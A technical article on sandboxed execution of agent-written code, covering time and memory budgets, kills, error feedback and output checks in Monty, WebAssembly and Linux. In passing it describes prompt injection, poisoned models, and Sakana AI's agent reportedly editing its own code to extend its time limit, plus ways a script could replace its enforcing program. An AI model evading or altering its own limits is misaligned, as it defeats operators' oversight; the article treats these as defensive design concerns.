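# Sandboxed execution of agent-written code: budget kills, error feedback and result-type checks

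## What happens when a host runs code that an agent wrote?

In sandboxed execution of agent-written code, a language model responds to a user's request with a short program, and other software runs it immediately, usually before anyone has read it. A model used this way is an *agent*, which works in steps by writing code and reading what the code returned. The *host* is the trusted program that receives the code and decides what reaches the user. It passes the code to a *worker*, a separate process that the host can kill. The worker runs the code in a *sandbox*, an environment where code can access only what the host has provided. A *run* is one execution of one script, from when the host passes it to the worker until it returns a result, fails with an error or is killed.

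The host can control a run without understanding the script. It can stop a script that exceeds its *budget*, the maximum time, memory, output or calls to the host allowed for a run. It can return the error from a failed script to the agent, which then writes another. It can also reject a result that isn't the type the caller required. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar division of roles, in which the agent owns the change it proposes and a "sandbox controller" owns the execution environment and the authority to start a run. An agent with that authority could start runs without limits.

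### Why agents write programs

In ordinary tool calling, the model names one function and its arguments, typically in JSON, a text format for structured data. The host runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then names the next function. Comparing prices in forty shops can take forty such rounds, and the model has to keep track of the prices throughout. A script can do the same work by looping over the shops and storing the prices in a variable.

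In an example from the documentation of Pydantic's *Monty*, a Python sandbox for model-written code, a model writes a three-line script to work out how long a bar of chocolate could power a lightbulb. The lines call a function `nutrition` to get the calories, convert them to hours, and print the answer, 26.7 hours for a 10-watt bulb. `nutrition` is a *host function*, which sandboxed code may call but which runs outside the sandbox with the host's authority. The script receives only the return value and has no file or network access of its own.

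Part of the case for code comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways of acting across 17 models of 2023: Python code (CodeAct), JSON, and text in a fixed format. On tasks that needed a single function call, most models did about as well or better with code. On 82 tasks that typically needed several calls, 12 of the 17 did best with code. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with code. But Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7% against 20.7%), and most of the open models solved almost no tasks in any format. The benefit seems to have depended on a model already being able to write working code, and Wang and colleagues found that code's advantage grew as models became more capable.

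In 2025 and 2026 several companies turned the idea into products in which the model writes a program that calls the host's tools. Pydantic lists Cloudflare's "code mode", Anthropic's "programmatic tool calling" and its code execution with MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools), and Hugging Face's agent library smolagents. All of them need a safe place to run the program.

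### Faulty code and malicious code

*Faulty* code contains an honest mistake, while *malicious* code is designed to do harm. An agent may write malicious code because of *prompt injection*, in which it takes text in the data it reads for instructions, or because the model itself pursues a goal its users do not want. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives both kinds of reason for building a sandbox: public programs have "unknown intent", and generated programs "are often incorrect". Codex solved 28.8% of the test set with one try per problem, so most of its programs were incorrect.

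An agent can write malicious code even if its model is not malicious. The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes prompt injection to the fact that the system prompt, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls share one context, in which the model does not distinguish instructions from data. A sentence that a customer typed into an order's comment field can therefore influence the script that adds up the orders. *SandboxEval* (2025) also raises the possibility that a developer deliberately trains a poisoned model.

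A host can observe what a script does, but not why. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a guide for smolagents users, gives the example of a script that is allowed to use Pillow, a harmless image library, and fills the disk by saving thousands of images. A poisoned model might write such a script as an attack, and an ordinary model might write it by mistakenly putting one line inside a loop instead of after it. The same limit on disk use stops both. Organisers of programming contests met this problem early. A contestant can attack a contest by submitting a short program that takes so long to compile that it blocks the judging of everyone else's work. But according to Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, the International Olympiad in Informatics limited compilation time after a legitimate submission took about 90 seconds to compile.

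A host still has to guard against malicious scripts, because they can stay within every limit and return a well-typed result. A script may need only a few milliseconds to copy customer addresses out through a carelessly written host function. Hugging Face considers a poisoned model unlikely, though not impossible, when the model and its provider are well known, and recommends running the code away from the user's own machine. The host also has to prepare for ordinary mistakes, because treating every failure as an attack would throw away many scripts that needed one small correction.

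### One task, four attempts

In this invented example, a sales manager asks an agent for last month's average order value in each region. The caller's *declared result type* is a mapping from text to numbers, so a chart can use the result directly. The host limits the script to five seconds and offers it one host function, `get_orders()`, which returns the orders as rows.

**Attempt 1** goes through the rows with a `while` loop and a counter but never increases the counter, so it keeps processing the first order. After five seconds, the host kills the run and tells the agent that the script ran out of time. Real systems also set limits in units other than time. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a test set-up that allows ten million interpreter steps per local run. A program that exceeds this limit returns a `StepLimitExceeded`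 error instead of hanging the session.

**Attempt 2** uses a `for` loop, which ends by itself. It looks up `row["region"]`, but the column's name is `sales_region`, so Python raises `KeyError: 'region'`. The host returns the *error trace* to the agent, which contains the exception type, its message and the chain of lines that led to it. The trace identifies which line failed and which name was wrong.

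**Attempt 3** finds the column, computes the averages and returns `{"North": "42.1 EUR", "South": "37.8 EUR"}`. The sales manager would have been happy with that, but the chart would not work because each value is text and the declared type requires a number. The host rejects the result and returns the reason.

**Attempt 4** drops the currency. In rewriting the script, the agent also changes the column that it averages:

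```python
groups = {}
for row in get_orders():
    groups.setdefault(row["sales_region"], []).append(row["unit_price"])
result = {region: sum(v) / len(v) for region, v in groups.items()}
```

The script finishes in time, raises no exception and returns `{"North": 14.3, "South": 12.9}`, a mapping from text to numbers, so the host passes it on. The amounts are wrong because the script used `unit_price`, the price of one item, instead of `order_total`, and most orders contain several items. Attempt 3, which the host refused, had the right amounts.

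*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, states that executing code verifies that it runs without error, not that the result is correct. The user has to make the final check, and the form of the answer affects how well they can do it. A user can spot an inverted trend in a figure at a glance, but not a wrong number in a sentence. The host in this example had nothing to compare 14.3 with, because the script was needed to find the average in the first place.

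### Contest judges and HumanEval

Programming contests also run strangers' code automatically, but with the advantage that the organisers know the answers. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces automatic judging back to Stanford University in 1961. A judge runs each submission on a series of test cases and checks, for each one, that the program ended without errors, stayed within its resource limits and produced output that meets the rules of the problem.

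The outcome is a short verdict. In Kattis' *How judging works*, the help page of a contest platform, the verdicts include Time Limit Exceeded, Memory Limit Exceeded, Run-Time Error, Wrong Answer and, for a program that prints far more than expected, Output Limit Exceeded. The categories vary between judges. DOMjudge (2024), another contest system, counts a program that asks for too much memory as a run-time error. According to its manual, a time-limit verdict may mean an endless loop or just a slow solution, so the programmer still has to find the cause. Researchers now grade programs written by language models in the same way. For example, *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) applies the contest verdicts and official test suites to model-written solutions.

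Contestants also attacked the judging system. Forišek recounts a submission that, instead of producing an answer, created a program called `fc`, the name of the tool the judge used to compare outputs. The judge then ran the fake `fc`, which copied the correct output into place, reported no differences and deleted itself. The limits on the run were irrelevant because the submission tampered with the check that came afterward. A host that validates results must use code that the agent's script could not have altered or replaced.

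The judge's method carried over to test sets for code-writing models. In 2021, Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. OpenAI's *human-eval* program runs the tests and marks each model-written solution "passed", "timed out" or "failed". OpenAI shipped the program with the line that executes the code disabled, so that users would read the warning about untrusted code before enabling it.

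In Hugging Face's adaptation of this program, a parent process starts a worker, and a timer inside the worker interrupts the solution when its time is up. The parent waits one second longer and then kills the worker if it is still alive. Any exception counts as "failed", whether the solution crashed or gave a wrong answer in a test. If the worker leaves no result, the parent records "timed out", even if the worker died for another reason, such as a crash of the Python interpreter. This mislabeling hardly matters for scoring a model, since every result except "passed" counts as zero. But an agent that had to repair the solution would look for an endless loop that doesn't exist.

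### The commit boundary

Maloyan's thesis sets out the whole cycle as an algorithm under the name Commit Boundary. Its inputs are the agent's code, a set of limits (maximum time, maximum memory and network access) and a switch that states whether a human is available to approve risky code. The host then proceeds as follows:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree. Code that does not parse comes back as `PARSE_FAILED`.
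2. It scans the tree for system calls, network use and file access, typically with 50 to 100 rules, and computes a risk score. Above a threshold, the host blocks the code or, if the switch is on, asks a person, who may refuse.
3. It allocates a container (an isolated environment on the same machine), applies the limits and runs the code. A timeout or a non-zero exit code gives `EXECUTION_FAILED`.
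4. It releases the container and validates the output. A bad output gives `OUTPUT_REJECTED`.
5. It writes the code, the result and the risk score to an audit log and commits the result, which means that it passes the result on.

A contest judge, HumanEval's test program and this algorithm would handle the four attempts from the illustration differently. The last column assumes that validation includes checking the declared result type, because the algorithm has an output check but does not define it.

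| Attempt | Contest judge | HumanEval | Commit Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: endless loop | Time Limit Exceeded | timed out | `EXECUTION_FAILED` |
| 2: `KeyError` | Run-Time Error | failed | `EXECUTION_FAILED` |
| 3: text for a number | Wrong Answer | failed | `OUTPUT_REJECTED` |
| 4: wrong column | Wrong Answer | failed | committed |

Only the systems that hold a reference answer catch attempt 4. The algorithm also stops at the error code and does not send an error trace back for another attempt. The agent in attempt 2 could not tell from `EXECUTION_FAILED` and an exit code that a column name was wrong, so the host must add that feedback for the agent to repair its code. Another weakness is that the host writes to the audit log only after the output has passed. Blocked and rejected scripts, which an investigator would want to see first, therefore leave no entry.

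Maloyan puts the overhead at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds per run when the host has to create a new container, and compares this with the time a model needs to write the code. Creating the container accounts for 200 to 500 milliseconds of the overhead, or about 50 if the host keeps a pool of containers ready. Four attempts, each in a new container, would add 1.2 to 3.2 seconds. Lighter sandboxes start faster. Pydantic, measuring its own product, reports 0.8 milliseconds to get a ready worker from a pool, compared with 195 for a new local container. Less evidence is available on how much protection the algorithm provides. In the thesis, average attack success fell from 53.7% to 12.4% on a benchmark of 847 attack scenarios, but the defence combined the commit boundary with five other mechanisms, so the test did not isolate the effect of running the code in a container and checking its output.

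## How does a host stop a script that exceeds its budget?

To stop a script from the inside, the interpreter can check the budget between instructions, or a WebAssembly runtime can build such checks into the compiled program. From the outside, the operating system can deny a memory request or end the process, or the host can kill the worker. The inside checks are *soft limits* because they usually end the run with a specific error and leave the worker running, but they only work while the script keeps reaching them. A *hard limit* works whatever the script is doing, but it destroys the worker and everything in its memory.

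Pydantic's Monty, the sandbox from the chocolate-bar example, uses both kinds, and its documentation lists the cases in which a limit fires late or not at all. Pydantic has changed the settings several times. The ones described here are from version 1.7.0, released on 24 November 2026 (Pydantic, 2026).

### Checks inside the interpreter

An interpreter runs a script as a series of small instructions, such as loading a variable or adding two values. It can check between instructions whether the script may continue. The simplest check counts instructions against a limit, such as the ten million interpreter steps mentioned earlier. This stops the same program at the same place every time. But a step count is a poor guide to how long the user has been waiting, because some instructions take much longer than others. Adding two numbers takes one instruction, and so does calling a built-in function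 that sorts ten million rows.

A clock measures the waiting directly. Reading the clock takes time, so an interpreter reads it only at certain points, called *checkpoints*. According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, a list of the Monty interpreter's known limitations, Monty reads the clock on every 256th instruction. At ten million instructions per second, that would be about once every 26 microseconds. If the time is up, Monty raises a `TimeoutError`.

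Built-in operations need their own checkpoints because each one runs as a single instruction. When Monty compares two lists or goes through an iterator, it checks the clock at every 64th item. When it searches a block of bytes, it normally checks every 64 KiB. Some operations have no checkpoints. Converting a string to upper case, for example, always runs to the end. Pydantic accepts this because the work grows only in proportion to the string's length, which the memory limit caps. Raising a number to a power and taking the remainder, a common step in cryptography, can run for about 0.2 seconds on a laptop before the first check. A script can therefore exceed a one-second budget by the length of the operation under way. Even if the script finishes, Monty checks the limits again when control returns to the host and fails the run if the time was up.

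Memory needs a different kind of check because a single instruction can request more than the machine has. The expression `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters, or about one terabyte, before the next checkpoint. Monty can predict the size from the string's length and the number of repetitions. It does this before allocating anything, according to Pydantic's user guide, *Resource Limits*. If the estimate is above 100 KB, Monty compares it with the remaining memory budget and raises a `MemoryError` if the result would not fit.

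This pre-check covers many operations whose result can be much larger than their input, including multiplying large integers, replacing text, padding, and formatting with a variable width. It also covers lists, sets and dictionaries that a script fills one element at a time, but Monty checks these only when the container has to move to a larger block of memory, which happens much less often than adding an element.

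The estimates tend to be too high. For an integer power, Monty multiplies the number of bits in the base by the exponent, then by four to leave room for intermediate values. This formula gives 2 MB for `10**1_000_000`, which takes up about 415 KB, so under a 1 MB budget Monty would reject a calculation whose result would fit. The estimates can also be too low. `re.findall`, which collects all matches of a text pattern, builds an extra object for every match if the pattern has several capture groups, and the pre-check does not count those objects.

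A check is of little use if the script can ignore its outcome. In ordinary Python, a script can catch a `MemoryError` or a `TimeoutError` like any other exception. An agent might write the following loop to retry after a bad row, without any intention of evading a limit:

```python
while True:
    try:
        process(rows)
        break
    except Exception:
        pass
```

If the host's timer raised an ordinary exception inside `process`, the loop would catch it and start again. The HumanEval test program has this weakness, but its parent process kills it one second later. In Monty, no `except` clause can catch a time or memory error. The only budget error a script can catch is the `RecursionError` that Monty raises when function calls nest too deeply, by default at the 1,001st level. Catching it is harmless because Monty raises it before the extra call begins, so nothing is left half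 done.

### Fuel and epochs in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that many programming languages can compile to. A runtime such as Wasmtime translates the instructions into machine code, which the processor executes directly. The runtime inserts budget checks into the program during translation because there is no interpreter loop to perform them.

A host can give the program a supply of *fuel*, a counter that decreases as the program executes instructions. When the fuel runs out, the runtime interrupts the program. Wasmtime's *Enum Timeout* describes the amount as the most the program may consume. Most instructions use one unit and a few use none, according to a 2024 reply on the forum of the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime.

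The other method, *epoch interruption*, moves the counting out of the program. A separate thread increases a global number, the epoch, at set intervals, and the program only compares this number with its own deadline. *wasmtime / PR #3699 Add epoch-based interruption for coop* (cfallin, 2022) proposed the method as a replacement for fuel with less overhead and placed the comparison at the start of every function and at every jump back to the top of a loop. Checking at these points is enough to catch an endless program, because code that neither loops nor calls a function soon ends.

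Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* puts the slowdown from epochs at around 10% and describes them as faster than fuel. However, epochs follow real time, so the same program with the same input may stop at different points on different runs, or it may finish. This hardly matters to a sales manager waiting for a chart, but it should matter to researchers who score models by whether their programs finish in time, because a slow but correct solution could pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel for anyone who needs repeatable runs. Memory can also make runs differ, since a request for more may succeed or fail depending on how much the machine has free. One remedy is to allocate the maximum before the program starts.

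A host can also run a standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Fuel and epochs then apply to the interpreter's own code, including its built-in functions. A long comparison that never reaches a checkpoint in Monty would still reach the checks that the runtime places in compiled loops and function calls. But the runtime works below Python and doesn't track Python lines or exceptions. It may also interrupt the interpreter halfway through an update, so the host should discard the whole instance afterwards.

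### Limits and kills in the operating system

The operating system can enforce a budget without any cooperation from the interpreter. On Linux and other Unix systems, the host can set *rlimits* (resource limits) on a process before giving it a script. The limit on CPU time has a lower, soft value and an upper, hard value. When the process reaches the soft limit, the kernel, the core of the operating system, sends a signal that ends the process by default, but the process can catch the signal, for example to save its work. When the process reaches the hard limit, the kernel kills it, and the process cannot prevent this. If a request for memory would exceed the limit on address space, the kernel refuses the request but lets the process continue. Python then normally raises a `MemoryError`.

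A process uses CPU time only while it is computing, so a script that sleeps for an hour uses almost none. The kernel also counts each process's CPU time separately. Child processes inherit the script's limits, but each starts its count at zero. Under a ten-second limit, a script with twenty children could use more than 200 seconds of CPU time.

Linux *cgroups* (control groups) organise processes in a hierarchy and limit the resources each group can use, according to the kernel documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015). A new process starts in its parent's cgroup, so a script and its child processes share one memory limit. If the group reaches that limit and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills one of the processes, or all of them if the host has chosen that option. Another setting, `pids.max`, caps the number of processes, so a script cannot start an unlimited number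 of them. The CPU setting caps only the rate of use, so an endless loop limited to half a processor runs at half speed but never ends. To stop the loop, the host needs its own clock and a way to kill the script.

The host must kill the script in a way that the script cannot block. Unix provides the signal `SIGKILL`, which a process can neither catch nor ignore. But killing a process does not kill its children. The system assigns them a new parent, and they keep running. If a script starts a separate program to convert a large video file and the host kills the script after five seconds, the converter continues to use the processor. The converter may also hold open the pipe through which the host reads the script's output, so a host that waits for the output to end can hang even though it killed the script on time.

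The usual solution is to put the worker and its children in a *process group* and send the signal to the whole group:

```python
worker = subprocess.Popen(["python", "script.py"],
                          start_new_session=True)
try:
    worker.wait(timeout=5)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    os.killpg(worker.pid, signal.SIGKILL)
    worker.wait()
```

The option `start_new_session` gives the worker its own process group, which its children join. Without it, the worker would share the host's group, and killing that group would also kill the host. A child can still leave the worker's group by starting a new session. A cgroup is stricter because a process can't leave it without permission to write to the cgroup's control files. Linux can also kill all of a cgroup's members with one command. Similarly, if a container has its own process numbering, the kernel kills all its other processes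 when its first process dies.

Monty's host kills only the worker process. Pydantic's *Worker execution (monty subprocess, monty-pool, Monty/AsyncMonty)*, which describes an earlier version, justifies this by saying that Monty gives scripts no way to start another process. If a worker did have a child process, the child would survive the kill and keep the output pipe open, as in the video example. Pydantic deliberately omits a group kill, arguing that an attacker who could start a process would already have escaped the sandbox. This is reasonable for faulty scripts, but it would leave the host no way to stop an attacker's process. To guard against that, the host can run its workers in a cgroup or a container.

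Monty can also connect to a remote worker that runs standard Python without any sandbox. That worker starts other processes, for instance to install packages, and depends on the container or virtual machine around it.

### Soft limit, hard ceiling and deadline in Monty

Monty groups runs into *sessions*, and each run can use variables from earlier runs in the same session. A worker serves one session at a time. By default the host replaces a worker after 1,000 sessions, which limits the damage from slow memory leaks and compromised workers.

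The memory budget that the host sets is a soft limit. The interpreter checks memory use at its checkpoints and ends the run with a `MemoryError` if the script has exceeded the budget. The worker's memory allocator enforces a hard limit a few MiB above the budget. The gap gives the interpreter room to build the error message after a script crosses the soft limit. If the script also uses up the gap before the next checkpoint, the allocator shuts the worker down. The worker exits with a status code reserved for this case, so the host can tell exhausted memory from other crashes.

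Some work, such as decoding the inputs and type-checking the script, is subject only to the hard ceiling because it happens outside the execution of Python code. Neither limit covers all of the worker process's memory. Both exclude, for instance, the program file itself and the unused memory between allocated blocks. Pydantic recommends an rlimit or a cgroup to limit the process as a whole.

The host can set one time budget for each run (`max_feed_duration_secs`) and another for each stretch of code between two calls to the host (`max_turn_duration_secs`). Both clocks stop while a host function is running. The interpreter enforces these budgets at its checkpoints, and the host sets its own deadline one second after the budget runs out. The extra second gives the interpreter time to raise its `TimeoutError` without losing the worker. If the worker has not responded by the deadline, the host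 kills it and starts a replacement.

By default, the host relies partly on the worker to report how much time a script has used. In the earlier version, a compromised worker could report too little and stretch every turn to the full budget plus the extra second. Version 1.7.0 does not renew the extra second when a run resumes after a call to the host. On Linux, the host can budget CPU time instead of elapsed time. It then reads the operating system's counter for the worker every five milliseconds, so it does not have to rely on the worker's figure.

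A third setting, `request_timeout`, kills any worker that takes longer than a fixed time to respond, regardless of the other budgets. Pydantic's *Pools* shows that it is off by default. The time and memory budgets are also off unless the host sets them, and the one-second backstop applies only when a time budget is set. A developer who creates a Monty pool without any settings therefore has no protection against an endless loop. The only limits that are always on are those on the depth of nested function calls and the number of calls to the host, each 1,000 by default.

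A budget set by the host sometimes has no effect. A developer who embeds Monty directly in a Rust program also has to install Pydantic's memory allocator. Without it, measured memory use is always zero, so the memory limit never triggers, and the developer gets no warning. Remote workers have no allocator-enforced limit.

### Three scripts under a one-second budget

In the following examples, the host allows one second and 100 MB per run and leaves all other settings at their defaults.

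**Script A** is an endless loop:

```python
while True:
    pass
```

Every 256 instructions, the interpreter checks whether the script has exceeded its one-second budget. If it has, the interpreter raises a `TimeoutError`, which reaches the host a fraction of a millisecond after the limit, and the worker keeps running.

**Script B** builds an enormous string:

```python
text = 'x' * 10**12
```

Monty estimates the result at a terabyte, compares this with the 100 MB budget and raises a `MemoryError` before allocating anything. The run ends almost at once, before the time budget runs out, and the worker survives. Without a memory budget, the request would have reached the allocator. On a machine that could not supply a terabyte, the allocation would have failed and killed the worker.

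**Script C** compares two nested structures:

```python
a = b = ()
for _ in range(40):
    a, b = (a, a), (b, b)
a == b
```

Each pass through the loop wraps the previous value in a new pair that contains it twice. After 40 passes the script has created 80 small objects and used very little memory. But the comparison follows every path through the structure, and the number of paths doubles with each level, to about a trillion. At a hundred million comparisons per second, this would take three hours. The comparison is a single instruction, so the 256-instruction check does not run. Monty's check on every 64th item does not run either, since no pair has more than two items.

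The interpreter cannot raise an error here, so the host has to stop the script. According to the user guide, the host kills the worker once the budget and the extra second have passed, about two seconds after the start. Pydantic's list of limitations contradicts this, saying that only `request_timeout` ends such a comparison. The notes to version 1.7.0 support the user guide, because they describe the backstop as covering hangs that the interpreter's own check cannot catch. Setting `request_timeout` is still safer, because if the list of limitations is right, script C would otherwise occupy its worker for the full three hours.

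| Script | What ends the run | When | Worker | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: endless loop | clock check in the interpreter | just after 1 second | survives | host must discard it |
| B: huge string | size estimate before allocation | at once | survives | host must discard it |
| C: nested comparison | kill by the host | after about 2 seconds | destroyed | lost |

If the last line of script C is changed to `repr(a)`, which turns the structure into text, Monty again reaches no checkpoint, but this time the text keeps growing. The script then crosses the remaining layer, the hard memory ceiling, and the allocator shuts the worker down, unless the host's deadline comes first.

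In May 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, examine the latest release of Monty. For projects of this kind, he gives the agent a code repository with full network access so it can install software and try it out. He concluded in *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) that the limits on time, memory, number of allocations and recursion depth "all appear to work as advertised".

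Willison's check is useful evidence from outside Pydantic, but it concerns an older design. Two of the four settings he names, `max_duration_secs` and `max_allocations`, no longer exist in version 1.7.0. Release 0.0.17, in which Pydantic still used `max_duration_secs`, ran scripts through a direct call and had no pool of workers. His check therefore probably did not cover the host's deadline or the replacement of killed workers, the mechanisms that matter for script C. The evidence for those mechanisms is Pydantic's own documentation.

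### What a kill leaves behind

After scripts A and B, the worker is still running and the session is still open, so Monty would run another script if the host sent one. However, Pydantic advises hosts to discard the session after any time or memory error.

Part of the reason is how the interpreter manages memory. It counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. Many operations raise a count when they start and lower it when they finish. If a limit stops an operation in between, the count stays wrong. In general, a count that is too high wastes memory, and one that is too low can make an interpreter free an object that the script still needs. Pydantic does not guarantee the state of memory after such an error.

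Even if the interpreter cleans up perfectly, a stopped script can also leave its own data incomplete. Suppose the agent in the sales example runs a script that adds up the orders for each region in a variable called `totals`, and the time limit ends it after 12,000 of 30,000 orders. The agent's next script in the same session returns the existing `totals`. The result has the declared type, so the host passes it on, although more than half of the orders are missing.

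Earlier versions of Monty prevented this mistake because they had one time budget for the whole session, and once a script had used it up, every later run failed with the same error. In version 1.7.0, each run starts with a fresh budget. This suits long conversations, in which an agent may run dozens of short scripts, but the run after a kill can now succeed, so the host has to close the session itself.

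Discarding a session loses little time, because the host can keep spare workers ready. The greater loss is the data that earlier runs had loaded or computed. A host can preserve this data by saving the session between runs and loading the saved copy into a new session after a kill. The copy must predate the failed run.

This isn't necessary when a script makes too many calls to the host, because Monty ends the run at the call itself, where the interpreter's memory is in a consistent state. The session remains usable, although any later run will end at its first call to the host. Variables may still be half finished, as with `totals`.

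Discarding the session also does not undo what the script did outside the sandbox. If the host has shared a directory with the script in "overlay" mode, Monty keeps the script's changes separate and drops them when the run ends. In "read-write" mode, the changes go to the real files and stay there. The host carries out these file operations for the script, and one already under way can finish after the host cancels the run and kills the worker. A script killed while replacing ten files may leave six new files and four old ones.

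### Keeping the limit out of the script's reach

All these limits work only if the script cannot change them. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, an agent system that runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to edit its own code to extend the time limit when experiments took too long. A limit in a file that the agent can edit offers no protection, nor does a timer that the script can switch off.

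Monty does not let a script change or read its budgets. It omits the standard Python function that raises the recursion limit. The host keeps the count of calls to the host in its own process, where the script cannot access it. When the host restores a saved session, the limits it sets for the new session override any looser ones in the saved copy. The disadvantage of hiding the budget is that well-behaved scripts cannot check whether time is running short and return a partial result. The host can let a script read how much time it has used, but this is off by default.

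Operating-system limits must also be out of the script's control. An ordinary process can lower its hard rlimit but cannot raise it again. A process with administrator rights can raise it, so a script that runs with those rights can remove the limit. A script can also remove a cgroup's limits if it can write to the cgroup's control files.

A script must also be unable to replace the program that enforces its limits. Unless the host specifies where Monty's worker program is, Monty looks for it in several places, including the directories the system normally searches for programs. If the host has given a script write access to one of those directories, the script could put its own program there, and the next worker might start without any limits. The contestant who replaced the judge's comparison tool with a fake `fc` used the same trick. Pydantic advises hosts that run untrusted code to specify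 the worker program's exact path if they cannot trust these search settings.

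## How large should a budget be, and what does it leave uncounted?

If the time limit is too low, the host kills correct scripts that needed a little longer, and if it is too high, the host spends compute and the user's time on scripts that were never going to finish. While a script is running, the host usually can't determine whether it is slow or will never finish, so the limit has to be based on how scripts generally behave.

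### Choosing the time limit

Let T be the time limit and X the time a script would take if nothing stopped it. F(T) is the share of correct scripts that finish within T, so the host wrongly kills the remaining 1 − F(T). A run lasts X or T seconds, whichever is less, so the average running time is E[min(X, T)]. This average includes faulty scripts, and an endless loop always runs for the full T.

Suppose a host runs 1,000 scripts a day (all numbers in this example are invented). Of these, 950 are correct: 800 take half a second, 100 take 3 seconds, 40 take 8 seconds and 10 take 40 seconds. The other 50 never end.

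| Limit T | Correct scripts killed | 1 − F(T) | Average cost per run | Total spent on endless scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 150 | 15.8% | 0.60 s | 50 s |
| 5 s | 50 | 5.3% | 1.20 s | 250 s |
| 10 s | 10 | 1.1% | 1.62 s | 500 s |
| 60 s | 0 | 0% | 4.42 s | 3,000 s |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 seconds saves 40 correct scripts and uses 420 more seconds of computing, or about 10 seconds per script saved. Going from 10 to 60 seconds saves another ten scripts but takes 2,800 more seconds, or 280 seconds each. The time per script saved rises because 50 of the 60 scripts still running after ten seconds will never finish.

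Whether 280 seconds is too much depends on the cost of a wrongful kill. The agent has to write another script, which takes time and money, and the new script may contain a mistake that the old one didn't. If a wrongful kill is as bad as c seconds of computing, and p is the share of scripts that are correct, the host should choose the T that gives the lowest value of

E[min(X, T)] + c · p · (1 − F(T)).

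With c = 60, ten seconds is the best of the four limits in the table. With c = 600, sixty seconds is best.

F is hard to find in practice. A host can't learn it from its ordinary logs, because when a run is killed, the host learns only that the script needed more than T. The host first has to run scripts for a while under a much looser limit. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, did this for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a lot of spare time and memory, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. They now allow eight hours per task, which the newest models rarely or never reach.

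Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule when they repaired an earlier version of the same benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software*. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution and its tests needed. A host that answers new requests has no known solution it can time, so the trial period is more useful to it.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) give some direct evidence on wrongful kills in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models on programming-contest problems, collected the programs that had exceeded a resource limit, and reran them with 100 times as much time. Depending on how they had trained the model, 16% to 40% of these programs passed every test, 5% to 14% ran out of memory, and 42% to 68% timed out again. Most of the killed programs would have failed under any reasonable limit, but a large minority were correct.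 A contest rightly rejects these slow programs because speed is part of the problem, but a sales manager would probably have accepted a correct average that took a minute.

These percentages are shares of the killed programs, so they are not estimates of 1 − F(T). In the invented example, 17% of the 60 scripts killed by a ten-second limit are correct, but the limit kills only 1.1% of all correct scripts.

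### Wall-clock time and CPU time

Unlike a CPU limit, a wall-clock limit also counts the time a script spends waiting for the processor. For a script that only computes, CPU time and wall-clock time are nearly the same on an idle machine but can differ greatly on a busy one.

Suppose a script needs three seconds of CPU time and has a five-second wall-clock limit. It finishes in time if it has a processor core to itself. If four such scripts share the core equally, each needs twelve seconds, so the limit kills all four after the core has done five seconds of work, and none returns a result. If the agents respond by sending new scripts, the machine stays overloaded and those scripts time out too. With a five-second limit on CPU time instead, all four scripts would finish, but their users would wait twelve seconds.

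Agents make this kind of overload likely because they use the processor in bursts, with long pauses while the model is writing. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured peak CPU use at 4 to 16 times a sandbox's average in most workloads, and 25 times in the most uneven one. A host that plans for average use can fit many more sandboxes on a machine, but some of their bursts will coincide.

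Li and colleagues tested the effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark that scores programs by their speed. They rescored the same finished programs on a machine that admitted new sandboxes according to its current load. The scores changed by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. When each sandbox had its full share of the machine reserved, rescoring changed the scores by only 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. But in another workload, reserving capacity left the processors only 23% busy on average. Their system, TideSand, holds back an agent's next command until the machine has room for it. A host that queues scripts like this should start counting time when the script starts running, or the script could use up its budget in the queue.

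False time-outs can also harm model training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a set-up in which a program that finishes on a training machine may time out in the remote sandbox, for example because it gets less processor time there. If the host counted this as a time-out on a correctness test, a correct program would receive a reward of −1, and training would steer the model away from it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an actual case of overload, in which large container images nearly filled the disks of the sandbox machines and the constant clean-up slowed some runs so much that they timed out. Training crashes became rare after the developers fixed most of the sandbox faults, but they fixed several at once, so the share of crashes caused by time-outs is unknown.

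CPU time is a fairer measure of the script's work, but it doesn't limit waiting. Pydantic therefore requires any host that switches Monty to CPU time to also set a wall-clock deadline for each response. A sensible arrangement is a tight CPU limit to catch endless loops and a looser wall-clock limit to protect the user from long waits.

### How much memory a script needs

Memory use is also uneven. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent on software-engineering tasks, without resource limits. CPU use averaged 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with another. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, and the peak lasted only seconds. A limit near the average would have killed this run at its first burst, while reserving enough for the peak would have left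 over 90% of the memory unused most of the time.

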